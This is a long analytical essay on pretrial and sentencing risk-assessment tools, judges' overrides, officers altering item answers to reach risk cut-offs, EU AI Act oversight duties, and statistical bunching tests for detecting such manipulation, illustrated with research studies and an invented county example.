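Court records show whether a decision matched a recommendation, but not whether the judge considered it. Goh and colleagues could not tell whether New York's judges rejected the tool's advice or never looked at it. Interviews are better evidence of this, although judges may describe their reasoning too favourably.

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts in different parts of the US, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of those courts. Many judges doubted the scores but used them anyway when they were short of time. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said the score was most useful when he had run into court unprepared and could jump straight to the number in the file.

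Other judges used the score to defend a decision. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited it to justify releasing someone the victim wanted locked up. A judge who wanted to go against the score could begin with "despite the" risk score and then give a moral assessment of the case. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions, so even frequent references to the score in a transcript are poor evidence that it affected those decisions.

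Judges override both high and low scores. Judge Garcia described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score came from a long criminal history. Esthappan later watched her interrupt a public defender who was relying on a client's low score. She ordered detention because the client had allegedly used a gun with a high-capacity magazine. Both decisions are defensible, and neither shows racial bias. But each judge decided personally which charges made the score irrelevant, so one judge could release a defendant whom another would jail with the same score.

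Judges face more political pressure over releasing defendants than over detaining them. If a judge releases someone against the tool's advice and that person hurts somebody, the judge's name may appear in the newspaper. Esthappan saw no comparable public accountability for detaining a person who would have caused no trouble. A low score can protect a judge who wants to release someone, but a judge who ignores it and orders detention risks little. This fits New York's figures, where judges in felony cases overrode recommendations for release far more often than recommendations against it.

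Sometimes judges don't use the tool at all. In Pennsylvania, a points tool introduced in 2020 estimates the risk that someone will get a new conviction after sentencing. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission stopped showing judges the score. If the risk is low or high, they see only the words "Additional Information", meant to prompt them to order a background report. Only two of the 15 judges interviewed for *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it changing a decision. Several of the judges didn't know where on the form to look, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check that the tool existed.

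Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to take part, but they probably knew more about risk tools than the average judge, so the others may use the tool even less. The commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports. The judges Esthappan studied chose when to cite the tool, but Pennsylvania's judges did not. If Pennsylvania's judges treated two people with the same hidden score differently, that would be ordinary sentencing disparity, not selective use of the tool.

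### What judges know, and whether it helps

Judges also have information that the tool lacks, which could explain an override gap without any bias. They may hear about the weapon, the victim's injuries or a mental health crisis. New York law requires judges to consider some things that the city's tool leaves out, such as a history of using or possessing firearms. If such facts are more common in one group than in another with the same score, judges will override the tool more often for the first group even if they respond to the facts the same way for everyone.

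Researchers can observe whether someone skips a court date or commits an offence in the community only if a judge releases that person. They therefore cannot directly check whether the people whom judges detained were riskier than their scores suggested.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 100 people with the same score. A judge releases 60 of them, 6 of whom miss court, and detains the other 40. If the judge had released everyone, between 6 and 46 people would have missed court, but the court's records would be the same whatever the true figure. If it was 10, the detained people were no riskier than the released people, and the judge did no better than chance at choosing whom to detain. If it was 26, half of the detained people would have missed court, compared with a tenth of those released, and the judge had identified a real difference in risk.

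The same problem affects the New York evidence. An earlier validation study found that 92% of people with violent felony charges attended every court date if the tool had recommended them for release and they were released. Goh and colleagues use this figure to argue that judges are too strict, but it excludes people who stayed in jail, who might have been less likely to attend.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the missing outcomes for bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. Cases there are assigned to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges therefore give some idea of what would have happened if strict judges had released the defendants they detained.

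Suppose three judges release 80%, 90% and 95% of low-scoring defendants. Of the people they release, 10%, 12% and 13% miss court or are arrested again, which the researchers call misconduct. Extending this linear trend to a judge who releases everybody gives an estimate of 14% for all low-scoring defendants. By repeating this at different score cut-offs, the researchers could estimate how much misconduct there would be if the algorithm alone decided whom to release. They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, because a strict judge will see less misconduct simply by releasing fewer people.

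About 90% of judges in this city did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm, so judges can use extra information to improve on a score.

The two sets of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for people who looked similar in the data. A court that limited the number of overrides would therefore restrict its best judges as much as its worst.

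The more and less accurate judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the less accurate judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race when deciding on money bail, and less to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They were also much more likely to have worked in law enforcement. They became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

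These estimates depend on how well the line predicts the outcomes of people whom even lenient judges detain. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they extended the line in other ways and used other definitions of misconduct. The estimates come from one city, so they cannot establish that New York's judges are equally poor at spotting risk. But they weaken the assumption that an unexplained override reflects useful information that only the judge has.

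The method also assumes that judges' only legitimate aim is to prevent misconduct before trial, but they have other aims in sentencing. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score. By the formula, this is a selective override that favours the young. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable, and the tool did not measure culpability. A judge could accept the score and still believe that a 19-year-old deserved a lighter sentence.

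### What would change if judges followed the tools more closely

The American Constitution Society (2018) estimated that if Kentucky's judges had always followed the tool, the pretrial release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. It rose by only 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges drifted back to their old habits, and that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, as The Intercept (2020) reported.

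RAND's researchers estimated that if judges who seldom follow release recommendations did so more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities in detention without harming public safety. Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did, but reoffending did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges. This comparison partly avoids the problem of missing outcomes because it covers everyone assigned to a judge, not only the people released. Its reliability still depends on how similar the two groups of defendants were.

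In Virginia, closer adherence might have had the opposite effect on racial disparities. When Stevenson and Doleac simulated full compliance with the sentencing tool, the probability of incarceration for Black defendants rose by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants, though not in every version of the analysis. For defendants under 23, it rose by 15 points relative to older defendants. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people.

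These results probably differ largely because of the tools. New York's tool recommends release about equally often for Black and white people, so most departures from it can only create or widen a gap. Virginia's sentencing tool gave Black defendants substantially higher scores on average, so following it exactly would have carried that difference into the sentences.

Overrides can also reduce a disparity that comes from the tool. Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania who use an algorithm to help screen calls about possible neglect. According to Pruss's summary of the study, the algorithm alone would have selected Black and white children for investigation at more unequal rates than the workers did. The workers considered each family's whole situation and allowed for the algorithm's limitations.

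If a tool overstates the risk for Black families, a worker who overrides it equally often for everyone will leave the error in place. Correcting it requires more lenient overrides for Black families than for white families with the same score, which the formula would count as a gap. A smaller disparity does not prove that the workers chose the right families, since an investigation may uncover neglect that would otherwise stay hidden. But the workers' example is a good reason not to treat every override gap as evidence of the decision-maker's bias.

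## Why checks on the score and the decision miss altered answers

If officers record harsher answers for one group, a judge who treats people with the same recorded score alike will treat some members of that group too harshly, even though the override gap is zero.

The other usual checks have the same weakness, because none of them requires anyone to find out what the defendant told the officer. To check accuracy, an analyst compares recorded scores with later arrests or missed court dates, often by calculating the AUC. To check calibration, the analyst compares how many people in each group reoffended among those with the same score. To audit overrides, someone counts how often decisions depart from the recommendation the software calculated from the recorded answers. A human reviewer, such as a supervisor, typically reads the completed form and considers whether the result looks reasonable.

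### Two hundred altered answers in an invented county

In the invented tool from earlier, being unemployed adds 1 point and a score of 5 or more is high risk. A person's true score is the score that correct answers would give. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people with a true score of 4 and 1,000 with a true score of 5. In both groups, 30% of the fours and 35% of the fives reoffend. The county releases everyone and supervises high-risk people more closely. We assume for now that this supervision doesn't affect reoffending.

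Officers record every answer for group A correctly. In group B, they enter "unemployed" for 20% of the people who should score four, although these 200 people have jobs. Whether the officers do this deliberately or out of habit doesn't change the figures. The 200 are no more dangerous than others who should score four, so 60 of them reoffend, the usual 30%.

| Check | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
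| People recorded at 4 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Reoffending at recorded score 4 | 30% | 30% |
| People recorded at 5 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Reoffending at recorded score 5 | 35% | 34.2% |
| AUC | 0.528 | 0.523 |
| Recorded overrides | 0 | 0 |
| Share rated high risk | 50% | 60% |

In group B, 1,200 people have a recorded 5. Of these, 1,000 are true fives, of whom 350 reoffend, and 200 are altered fours, of whom 60 reoffend. Together, 410 of the 1,200 reoffend, or 34.2%. The gap between the groups is only 0.8 percentage points because the altered cases are a sixth of the total and their risk is only 5 percentage points lower (5 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.8).

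Chance alone could easily produce a gap this small. The standard error of the difference between two rates is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

With 1,000 people at 35% and 1,200 at 34.2%, this comes to about 2 percentage points, more than twice the gap itself. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap with the conventional 5% significance test, the county would need this many people in each group:

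n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 51,000

All 51,000 people would need a recorded score of 5. Virginia's pretrial agencies investigate fewer people than that in a year, across all scores and groups.

Calibration checks work better when altered answers give the same score to people with very different risks. If people with a true score of 4 reoffended at 15% instead of 30%, the gap at a recorded 5 would be 3.3 percentage points, and about 3,100 people in each group would be enough to detect it. But most points tools have many scores, so one extra point usually makes only a modest difference to the risk. The people easiest to push over a cut-off are just below it, and they are hard to detect because their risk is usually close to that of people just above it.

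Even a county with enough data could misread the result. The tool's weights in this example are fine, but an analyst who found that group B reoffends slightly less often than group A at a score of 5 might reasonably conclude that the weights are unfair to group B and ask the developer to change them. If the county detained everyone with a score of 5, it would have no reoffending data at that score and could not run the check.

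The last row of the table shows that 60% of group B was rated high risk, against 50% of group A. Among people who did not reoffend, 48% of group A and 59% of group B were rated high risk on the officers' forms. But suppose that group B's honest scores were 1,200 fives and 800 fours. Its high-risk share would still be 60%, and its false alarm rate would be 58%. In that group 660 people would reoffend, compared with 650 in the group with altered answers, so an analyst would have to notice a difference of ten among 2,000 people to tell the two apart. A high-risk share of 60% is therefore a good reason to look at the answers, but it can't show whether anyone altered them.

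A supervisor who opens one of the 200 files will see "unemployed", a total of 5 and a rating of high risk. The addition is correct and the rating follows from the answers, so the supervisor has no reason to query the file.

Alterations that help people are just as hard to find. If officers instead took a point off 20% of group A's scores of 5, group A's high-risk share would fall to 40%. The reoffending rate among its members with a recorded score of 4 would be 30.8%, again 0.8 points from the other group's.

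### Limits on overrides can move discretion into the answers

Suppose that officers in this county used to record the 200 people in group B as employed, with a score of 4, and then openly override their risk level to high. An override audit would have detected the problem immediately, since officers overrode the level for 20% of the people who scored 4 in group B and none of those in group A.

The county then requires a supervisor's signature for every override. Officers who don't want to ask for 200 signatures enter "unemployed" instead. The override gap falls from 20 points to zero, and the county reports that its officers now treat both groups alike. The same 200 people are still rated high risk and under the same extra supervision.

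Virginia's 15 percent limit on overrides creates this kind of incentive, and a cut-off that decides who gets help can create it too. Myhill and colleagues watched police officers in forces that expected a certain number of "yes" answers for a high-risk grade. Some officers called cases "high-medium" and seemed uncomfortable choosing the higher grade without enough "yes" answers. One officer thought a frightened victim who had asked for protection should be high-risk, but she was graded medium and could not have it because the funding covered only high-risk victims. An officer in that position can help her by recording a few more "yes" answers. Nobody appears to have measured whether altered answers become more common after an agency restricts overrides.

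Discretion can also move from scoring to later stages. Kentucky's central scoring leaves a local officer little chance to alter an answer, but Riley warns that this standardisation may only postpone the variation, for example to the officer's report to the judge. An agency that audits only one stage can therefore see an improvement there while defendants' outcomes stay the same.

### A judge may count one opinion twice

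When an officer influences both the score and the written comments, the judge may mistake them for separate pieces of evidence. The reports Riley describes include the answer to each item and the tool's recommendation, and the officer's comments may come with them.

A judge might think that one in five defendants on a certain charge will miss court, which is odds of 1 to 4. She believes that a high score doubles these odds, and that a worried comment from an experienced officer doubles them again. If the score and the comment are independent, the odds become 4 to 4, a 50% chance of missing court. But the officer may have had a hunch that the defendant uses drugs, which led both to the comment and to the "yes" on the drug item that made the score high. The judge then has one piece of evidence instead of two, and the odds should be 2 to 4, or 33%.

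The double counting will usually be partial, because the score also includes record items unrelated to the officer's hunch. A careful judge could also notice that the drug item and the comment are about the same thing. Double counting can happen even when the officer has altered nothing and sincerely reads a vague item harshly. In either case, an override audit would count the judge's decision as agreement with the tool, although the officer's impression influenced the score, the comment and the decision.

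### Models trained on altered answers

Developers use old cases to train machine-learned models and to set or update the weights in many points tools. If the answers in those cases are wrong, the errors carry over into the new tool.

In the invented county, a developer who pools both groups will find 1,800 people with a recorded score of 4, of whom 30% reoffended, and 2,200 with a recorded score of 5, of whom 34.5% did. The extra point seems to add 4.5 percentage points of risk, when it really adds 5. The developer therefore gives unemployment slightly too little weight, and the new tool also applies this weight to group A, whose answers were all correct. A more flexible model that also uses postcodes might give "unemployed" less weight in the areas where group B lives. Its predictions would then be right on average for group B but would understate the risk for people in those areas who really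 are out of work.

Altered answers can also look correct in the data. If we no longer assume that supervision has no effect, officers who watch the 200 altered cases more closely might discover ten offences that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Recorded reoffending among people in group B who scored five would then rise from 410 to 420 out of 1,200, which is exactly 35%. The calibration gap would disappear, and a developer would have no reason to doubt the answers.

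Myhill and colleagues worry about a similar feedback loop in domestic-abuse work. Officers record coercive control less reliably than physical assaults, so a model trained on their answers will tend to overlook victims of coercive control. If police then pay less attention to these victims, they will record even less of the abuse.

Police records predicted later violence better than the DASH questionnaire did, but they also depend on the attending officer. Myhill and colleagues point out that the officer's first investigation, which includes the DASH interview, also determines how the police classify the crime. Training models on records alone reduces the influence of any single answer, but an officer who doesn't recognise stalking will leave it out of both the questionnaire and the crime record.

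### When a reviewer can catch a wrong score

People do sometimes correct bad scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016 a statistical model has given each report a score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child will have to leave home is 18 or higher, the system labels the case a mandatory investigation, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

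For more than a year, a fault made some database queries wrongly return zero, including queries about a family's earlier contact with child welfare. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The researchers calculated the correct scores and compared them with what the screeners did, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

The screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than they matched the scores on their screens. Of the reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and around 30% of the rest. Social workers offered services in more than half of the investigated cases that should have scored higher, compared with 15% of the others. This suggests that the screeners had good reason to be concerned.

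They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They overrode the mistaken labels somewhat more often, even though this meant asking a supervisor, but still followed most of them. Some of these investigations were probably justified anyway, because a family whose score should have been 17 instead of 18 is hardly low-risk.

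The screeners did not have to realise that the system was broken, because they had listened to the call and could look up the family's history in the same data system that the faulty queries had misread. They had also done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions explain much of the result, though they could not test this by changing one condition at a time. They also wonder whether screeners who have only worked with a score would do as well.

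The fault differed from an altered answer because the screeners had not caused it. A pretrial officer who enters "unemployed" for a man with a job may know that he works, but is unlikely to report the error. The judge has no reason to protect the officer's answer, but usually knows only what is on the form. To catch an altered answer, a reviewer must be someone other than the officer who entered it and must have information that did not come through that officer.

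A defence lawyer often meets both conditions, since the client can tell the lawyer about the job. But the lawyer may have little time to phone the employer. According to Riley, Virginia's judges and prosecutors can read the pretrial report in advance, while others receive it at the hearing.

Judges may also correct errors more readily in one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research from Maryland on sentencing recommendations that were wrong because of human error. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly too lenient in violent cases. If a court relied on its judges to notice mistakes, the errors that remained would therefore not be random.

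### Oversight policies concentrate on the output

Many governments nevertheless rely on a human reviewer as the main safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions have almost no effect on the tools covered here, because an officer or a judge already makes the final decision.

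Green has two objections. First, most research finds that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. They defer to it when they shouldn't, or override it in ways that make decisions worse, and explaining how the algorithm works has not reliably helped. Second, a promise of human oversight makes a poor tool seem safe to adopt, and shifts the blame for its mistakes from the officials who chose it to the staff who use it.

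One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court also required each score to come with a list of known concerns about the tool. That list may make a judge more sceptical of every score, but it does not show whether an officer altered a particular defendant's answers.

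The Allegheny study is evidence against Green's first objection, and he cites it as an exception. The two are easy to reconcile because people in many of the experiments behind his argument had to improve on a prediction with little information of their own, while the Allegheny screeners had the call and the family's records. His evidence is therefore a good reason to doubt that a judge with only the form can correct a score, but a weaker reason to doubt that a reviewer who can check the facts can do so.

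Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a prediction or decision, as do most of the policies he criticises. This definition leaves out the officer who filled in the form beforehand. His advice to improve a flawed algorithm or stop using it would not help the invented county, whose formula works well when the answers are right.

His alternative, institutional oversight, is more promising. An agency would have to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm and give evidence that its plans for human oversight work. The public would have to be able to review this justification before the agency could go ahead. Green doesn't ask for evidence about how staff record answers, but the same procedure could require it. His point about blame applies here too. If an audit finds altered answers, the agency may punish the officers and keep the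 vague items, short interviews and override limits that encouraged the changes.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed rules on oversight of this kind. It distinguishes providers, who develop or sell a system, from deployers, such as police forces, who use it. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to make sure that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, notice anomalies and interpret its output (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). These people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output (copy published by activeMind.legal).

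Article 14 specifically mentions automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe as the tendency to over-rely on AI outputs. An officer who changes answers until the system produces the risk level he wants is instead relying on it too little. A supervisor watching for anomalies is unlikely to see one, because the system is working normally on a false answer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out deployers' own duties under the AI Act. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they control the input data, they must ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. The article doesn't mention whether the data are correct. Whether someone has a job is relevant to a risk score even if the recorded answer is false. A lawyer might argue that answers that are systematically wrong for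 one group are not representative, but this reading is untested. EU data protection law separately requires personal data to be accurate, and the AI Act leaves that duty in place.

Deployers must also keep the logs that the system generates automatically, for a period that suits its purpose and is at least six months. These logs may not show that an officer replaced "employed" with "unemployed", depending on what the system records. Studies of reoffending usually follow people for a year or more, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have them when the outcomes prompted it to check for altered answers.

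None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the group of high-risk uses that includes law enforcement, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

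These rules may not cover some risk tools. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, which could include a simple points table. Spain's VioGén-2 might also fall outside the Act, depending on how regulators treat a fixed formula whose weights came from statistics.

The 2026 regulation acknowledges that bias can result from what deployers do as well as from how providers build a system, and it mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. It allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A police force could use this permission to compare its officers' answers across ethnic groups, but the regulation expressly does not require it to.

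## Statistical tests for altered answers and selective overrides

To look for altered answers, an agency needs the answer to every item in each case, the officer who entered the answers, the person's group and the final decision. It probably has this data already. With only total scores, it can run some of the tests below, but not the ones that identify which item or officer is responsible.

The agency should first recalculate each total from the item scores. When UCJC, a criminal justice research centre at the University of Utah, tried to validate the revised Level of Service Inventory (LSI-R) in Utah, it found totals that did not match the sum of the items, combinations of answers that the rules prohibit, and forms with too many blanks to be valid. The researchers studied these errors instead of the tool's accuracy. Such mistakes can make scores cluster on one side of a cut-off, or hide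 a real cluster, even when no one is trying to reach a particular risk level.

### Too many people just above a cut-off

Bunching is an excess of cases just to one side of a cut-off. In the invented county, group A has 1,000 people at a recorded score of 4 and 1,000 at 5, while group B has 800 at 4 and 1,200 at 5 because of the 200 altered answers.

To test for bunching, an analyst takes everyone with one of these two scores and compares the share above the cut-off. It is 50% in group A and 60% in group B. The standard error of the difference is:

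SE = √[(0.5 × 0.5)/2,000 + (0.6 × 0.4)/2,000] ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The 10-point gap is more than six standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The calibration gap in the same data was less than half a standard error. The county would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, compared with 51,000 for the calibration check. The bunching test needs far fewer people because it counts those who moved and doesn't depend on whether they reoffend.

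However, it assumes that the two groups would have the same distribution of scores if every answer were right. Group B could have 800 fours and 1,200 fives even if every answer were right. The analyst should therefore repeat the comparison at pairs of scores where the risk level does not change. The figures below are invented.

| Scores compared | Does the level change? | Gap if officers aimed for "high" | Gap if group B's honest scores are higher |
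| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | No | 0 points | 8 points |
| 4 and 5 | Yes | 10 points | 10 points |
| 6 and 7 | No | 0 points | 9 points |

If the gap appears only at the cut-off, someone was probably aiming for the higher level, because generally higher scores in group B should produce a gap all along the scale. The pairs 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, don't work for this check because the altered cases have already changed the number of fours and fives.

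The test can completely miss wrong answers that officers enter out of habit. Suppose that group B has 1,000 people at each true score, and officers enter "unemployed" by default for a fifth of the people at every score. This moves 200 people from 4 to 5, but it also moves 200 from 3 to 4 and 200 from 5 to 6. The county still has 1,000 people at 4 and 1,000 at 5. As many people as before are wrongly rated high risk, but there is no bunching.

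### The density test and whole-number scores

Economists developed a formal version of this test for another purpose. In a regression discontinuity design, a researcher compares people just above and just below a cut-off to estimate the effect of something that changes at that point, such as closer supervision. The comparison is fair only if nobody has chosen which people end up on which side. In *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, McCrary (2007) proposed checking this by testing whether the density of cases jumps at the cut-off. As he expected, he found sorting around the winning line in roll-call votes in the US House of Representatives, but not in elections to the House.

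The density test compares the scores with a smooth curve, so it needs no second group. But it can miss manipulation, most obviously when movements cancel out. If officers raise 200 people from 4 to 5 and lower another 200 from 5 to 4, the counts do not change, although 400 people now have the wrong level. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Ishihara and Sawada, 2020) sets out an additional assumption that the test needs to detect any manipulation.

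The usual density tests work best when many different values lie close to the cut-off, as with incomes or vote shares. A points tool gives whole-number scores, so only one score lies immediately on each side of the cut-off. Frandsen (2017), in *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections*, showed that the usual tests can perform poorly on such data, and proposed a test based on the number of cases exactly at the cut-off. If the counts follow a smooth enough curve across scores, analysts can calculate how much that number should vary by chance.

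In the simplest case, the counts at 4, 5 and 6 lie on a straight line, and a third of the people with those scores should be at 5. Suppose that 900 people in group B score 6. The three scores then cover 2,900 people, so about 967 should be at 5, give or take 25. The county has 1,200, an excess of 233. The true counts were 1,000, 1,000 and 900, which are not quite on a straight line, so 33 of the excess comes from the curve and 200 from altered answers. The analyst has to decide in advance how much curvature to allow, because allowing too little produces false alarms and allowing too much hides real alterations.

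Some tools produce bunched scores even when every answer is correct. In Virginia's pretrial tool, four of the eight items carry 2 points, and every cut-off comes just after an even number. A defendant with only 2-point items scores 2, 4, 6 or 8, always just below a cut-off. If few defendants have any 1- or 3-point items, accurate scores will bunch at the even numbers, and a density test could wrongly suggest leniency. Comparing two groups' scores helps only if both groups have a similar mix of items.

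### Raised scores in Washington State

Georgios Georgiou found manipulation of this kind in a real correctional tool. In 1999 Washington State decided to base supervision after release on risk, which it measured with the LSI-R. The maximum score was 54, according to WSIPP's *Washington's Offender Accountability Act*, and the corrections department combined the score with measures of the harm a person had done to assign one of four levels.

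Georgiou (2018) reports in *The innovative bureaucrat* that staff used the risk tool in an unusual way that moved many people to a higher supervision level. He used a regression discontinuity design to work out how they did it, then reconstructed the scores without the manipulation. The manipulated scores predicted serious reoffending better than the reconstructed ones, especially among high-risk people. He concluded that the authorities had good reason to manipulate the scores.

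This finding is a reason not to treat every bunch of scores as misconduct. It also differs from most studies of open overrides, in which officers' changes made predictions worse. Closer supervision can expose more offences, which would make the raised scores look more accurate than they were, but this seems less likely for serious offences than for minor ones. The benefit to the public was less clear, because Georgiou's dissertation, *Essays on the Economics of Criminal Justice Administration*, compared people with similar risk and found that those who got more supervision did not reoffend less.

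The dissertation also tested for selective treatment and found no conclusive evidence that staff bumped up some groups more than others. In a later analysis of a statewide sample, Georgiou (2021) found no evidence that the authorities targeted particular groups, including those with higher reoffending rates. Staff can therefore manipulate scores on a large scale without detectable bias between groups, so an agency that finds bunching still has to test for bias separately.

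### Finding individual officers: speeding tickets in Florida

The best example of a bunching test that identifies individual officers comes from traffic policing. In Florida, the fine for driving 10 miles per hour over the limit is about $75 higher than for 9 over. Officers usually know how fast the driver was going but can write a lower speed on the ticket. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2018) analysed 1,142,628 speeding tickets that 1,591 highway patrol officers wrote between 2005 and 2015. Many were for exactly 9 over and very few were for 10.

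White drivers benefited more from reduced speeds on tickets. According to Gigafact's *Is there evidence of racial disparities in traffic stops in Florida?*, 34% of white drivers' tickets were for 9 mph over the limit, compared with 25% of minority drivers' tickets. But minority drivers might have been driving faster, which couldn't be checked because the data contained only the speed written on the ticket.

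Goncalves and Mello solved this by using the officers who rarely or never gave discounts. About a third of officers wrote fewer than 2% of their tickets for 9 mph over the limit. Goncalves and Mello treated the speeds on these officers' tickets as the true distribution of speeds among ticketed drivers. This is reasonable only if strict and lenient officers stop similar drivers. Among stops in the same place and period, drivers' characteristics did not predict whether they got a lenient officer, and strict officers wrote about as many tickets a day as lenient ones.

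The strict officers' tickets suggested that minority drivers were going only 0.4 miles per hour faster than white drivers, once the researchers had accounted for the county and the driver's characteristics. To measure the difference in treatment, they estimated this equation for the chance that a ticket is for 9 over:

P(9 over) = β₀ + β₁·White + β₂·Lenient + β₃·(White × Lenient) + controls

The variables "White" and "Lenient" each equal 1 or 0. β₁ is the gap between white and minority drivers when the officer is strict, which reflects how they drove. β₂ is the discount that lenient officers give minority drivers, and β₃ is the extra discount they give white drivers. In the main comparisons, β₃ was estimated to be at least 6 percentage points, and the average chance of a 9-over ticket from a lenient officer was 45%. Averaged over all officers, including the strict ones, the difference was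 4 points. Much of the rest of the raw gap arose because minority drivers were more often in areas where officers gave everyone fewer discounts. Kentucky's judges differed from one another in a similar way.

Goncalves and Mello then estimated a separate β₃ for each officer. The most common value was zero, and the median was about 3 percentage points. But an officer at the 90th percentile was 12.8 points more likely to give a white driver a discount than a minority driver. Chance can't explain the differences between officers, because the estimates had a standard deviation of 6.8 points and an average standard error of only 1.4. In the 2018 version of the paper, 40% of officers accounted for the whole disparity. The published version (Goncalves and Mello 2021) estimates that 42% of officers discriminated.

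Two of their checks are useful to anyone copying the method. First, the tickets also bunched at multiples of five, such as 15 and 20 over the limit, because officers without a radar gun often estimated the speed. Tickets that recorded radar use had no such bunches. Second, the researchers used Frandsen's test to identify the strict officers individually and found almost the same people as with the 2% rule.

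For a risk tool, the equivalent of a strict traffic officer is a pretrial officer whose scores do not bunch at any cut-off. If a rota distributes defendants among officers, the analyst can use these officers' scores to estimate the true distribution in each group, without assuming that the groups are alike. This estimate is less reliable than in Florida, because a strict traffic officer records a speed he has observed, whereas a pretrial officer who never aims at a cut-off may still read "history of drug abuse" too harshly for one group at every score. The method also fails if every officer alters answers. Scores also leave out people who were never interviewed, just as the ticket data left out drivers who got only a warning.

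### Answers that decide the level

An agency that records item answers can look directly at the cases where an answer makes a difference. Let *r* be the total from all the other items, *w* the weight of the item in question and *c* the cut-off. A "yes" decides whether the person reaches the cut-off only if:

c − w ≤ r < c

With a cut-off of 5, the 2-point drug item is pivotal only when the other items total 3 or 4. At 2, a "yes" brings the score to just 4, and at 5 the person is already at high risk. (The invented tool has another cut-off between low and medium risk, but the county treats those two levels alike, so officers have little reason to aim for it.)

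People with longer records may well use more drugs, so the share of "yes" answers can rise with *r* even when officers are honest. It should rise gradually, though, without a jump at 3 and a return to the old trend at 5. Suppose that each group has 400 people at each total:

| Total from other items | "Yes" on drug item, group A | "Yes" on drug item, group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
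| 3 (pivotal) | 25% | 35% |
| 4 (pivotal) | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 35% | 35% |

The jump is the average rate at 3 and 4 minus the average rate at 2 and 5. In group A it is 27.5% − 27.5%, or zero. In group B it is 37.5% − 27.5%, or 10 points, with a standard error of 2.3 points. The difference between the groups is therefore also 10 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points. Both the jump in group B and the difference between the groups are too large to attribute to chance.

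Unlike the basic bunching test, this one still works if group B's honest scores are higher or its members use more drugs, as long as the true rate changes smoothly from one total to the next. It also points to a particular item. An analyst can calculate the same jump for each officer, but if an officer has only ten people from group B at each total, the estimate would have a standard error of about 15 points.

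The total from the other items has to be right. If officers also alter the employment answer, some people will appear in the wrong row, which can blur or shift the jump. It is safer to sort people by their record items alone and then test all the judgement items together. In the invented tool, the judgement items can decide the level when the record items total 2, 3 or 4.

A real jump still doesn't prove that the extra answers are false. An officer who gives borderline cases a second look might uncover drug use that a quick interview missed. The test shows that officers answer differently when the answer could change the result. If they do so for only one group, they are treating that group differently even if every extra "yes" is true.

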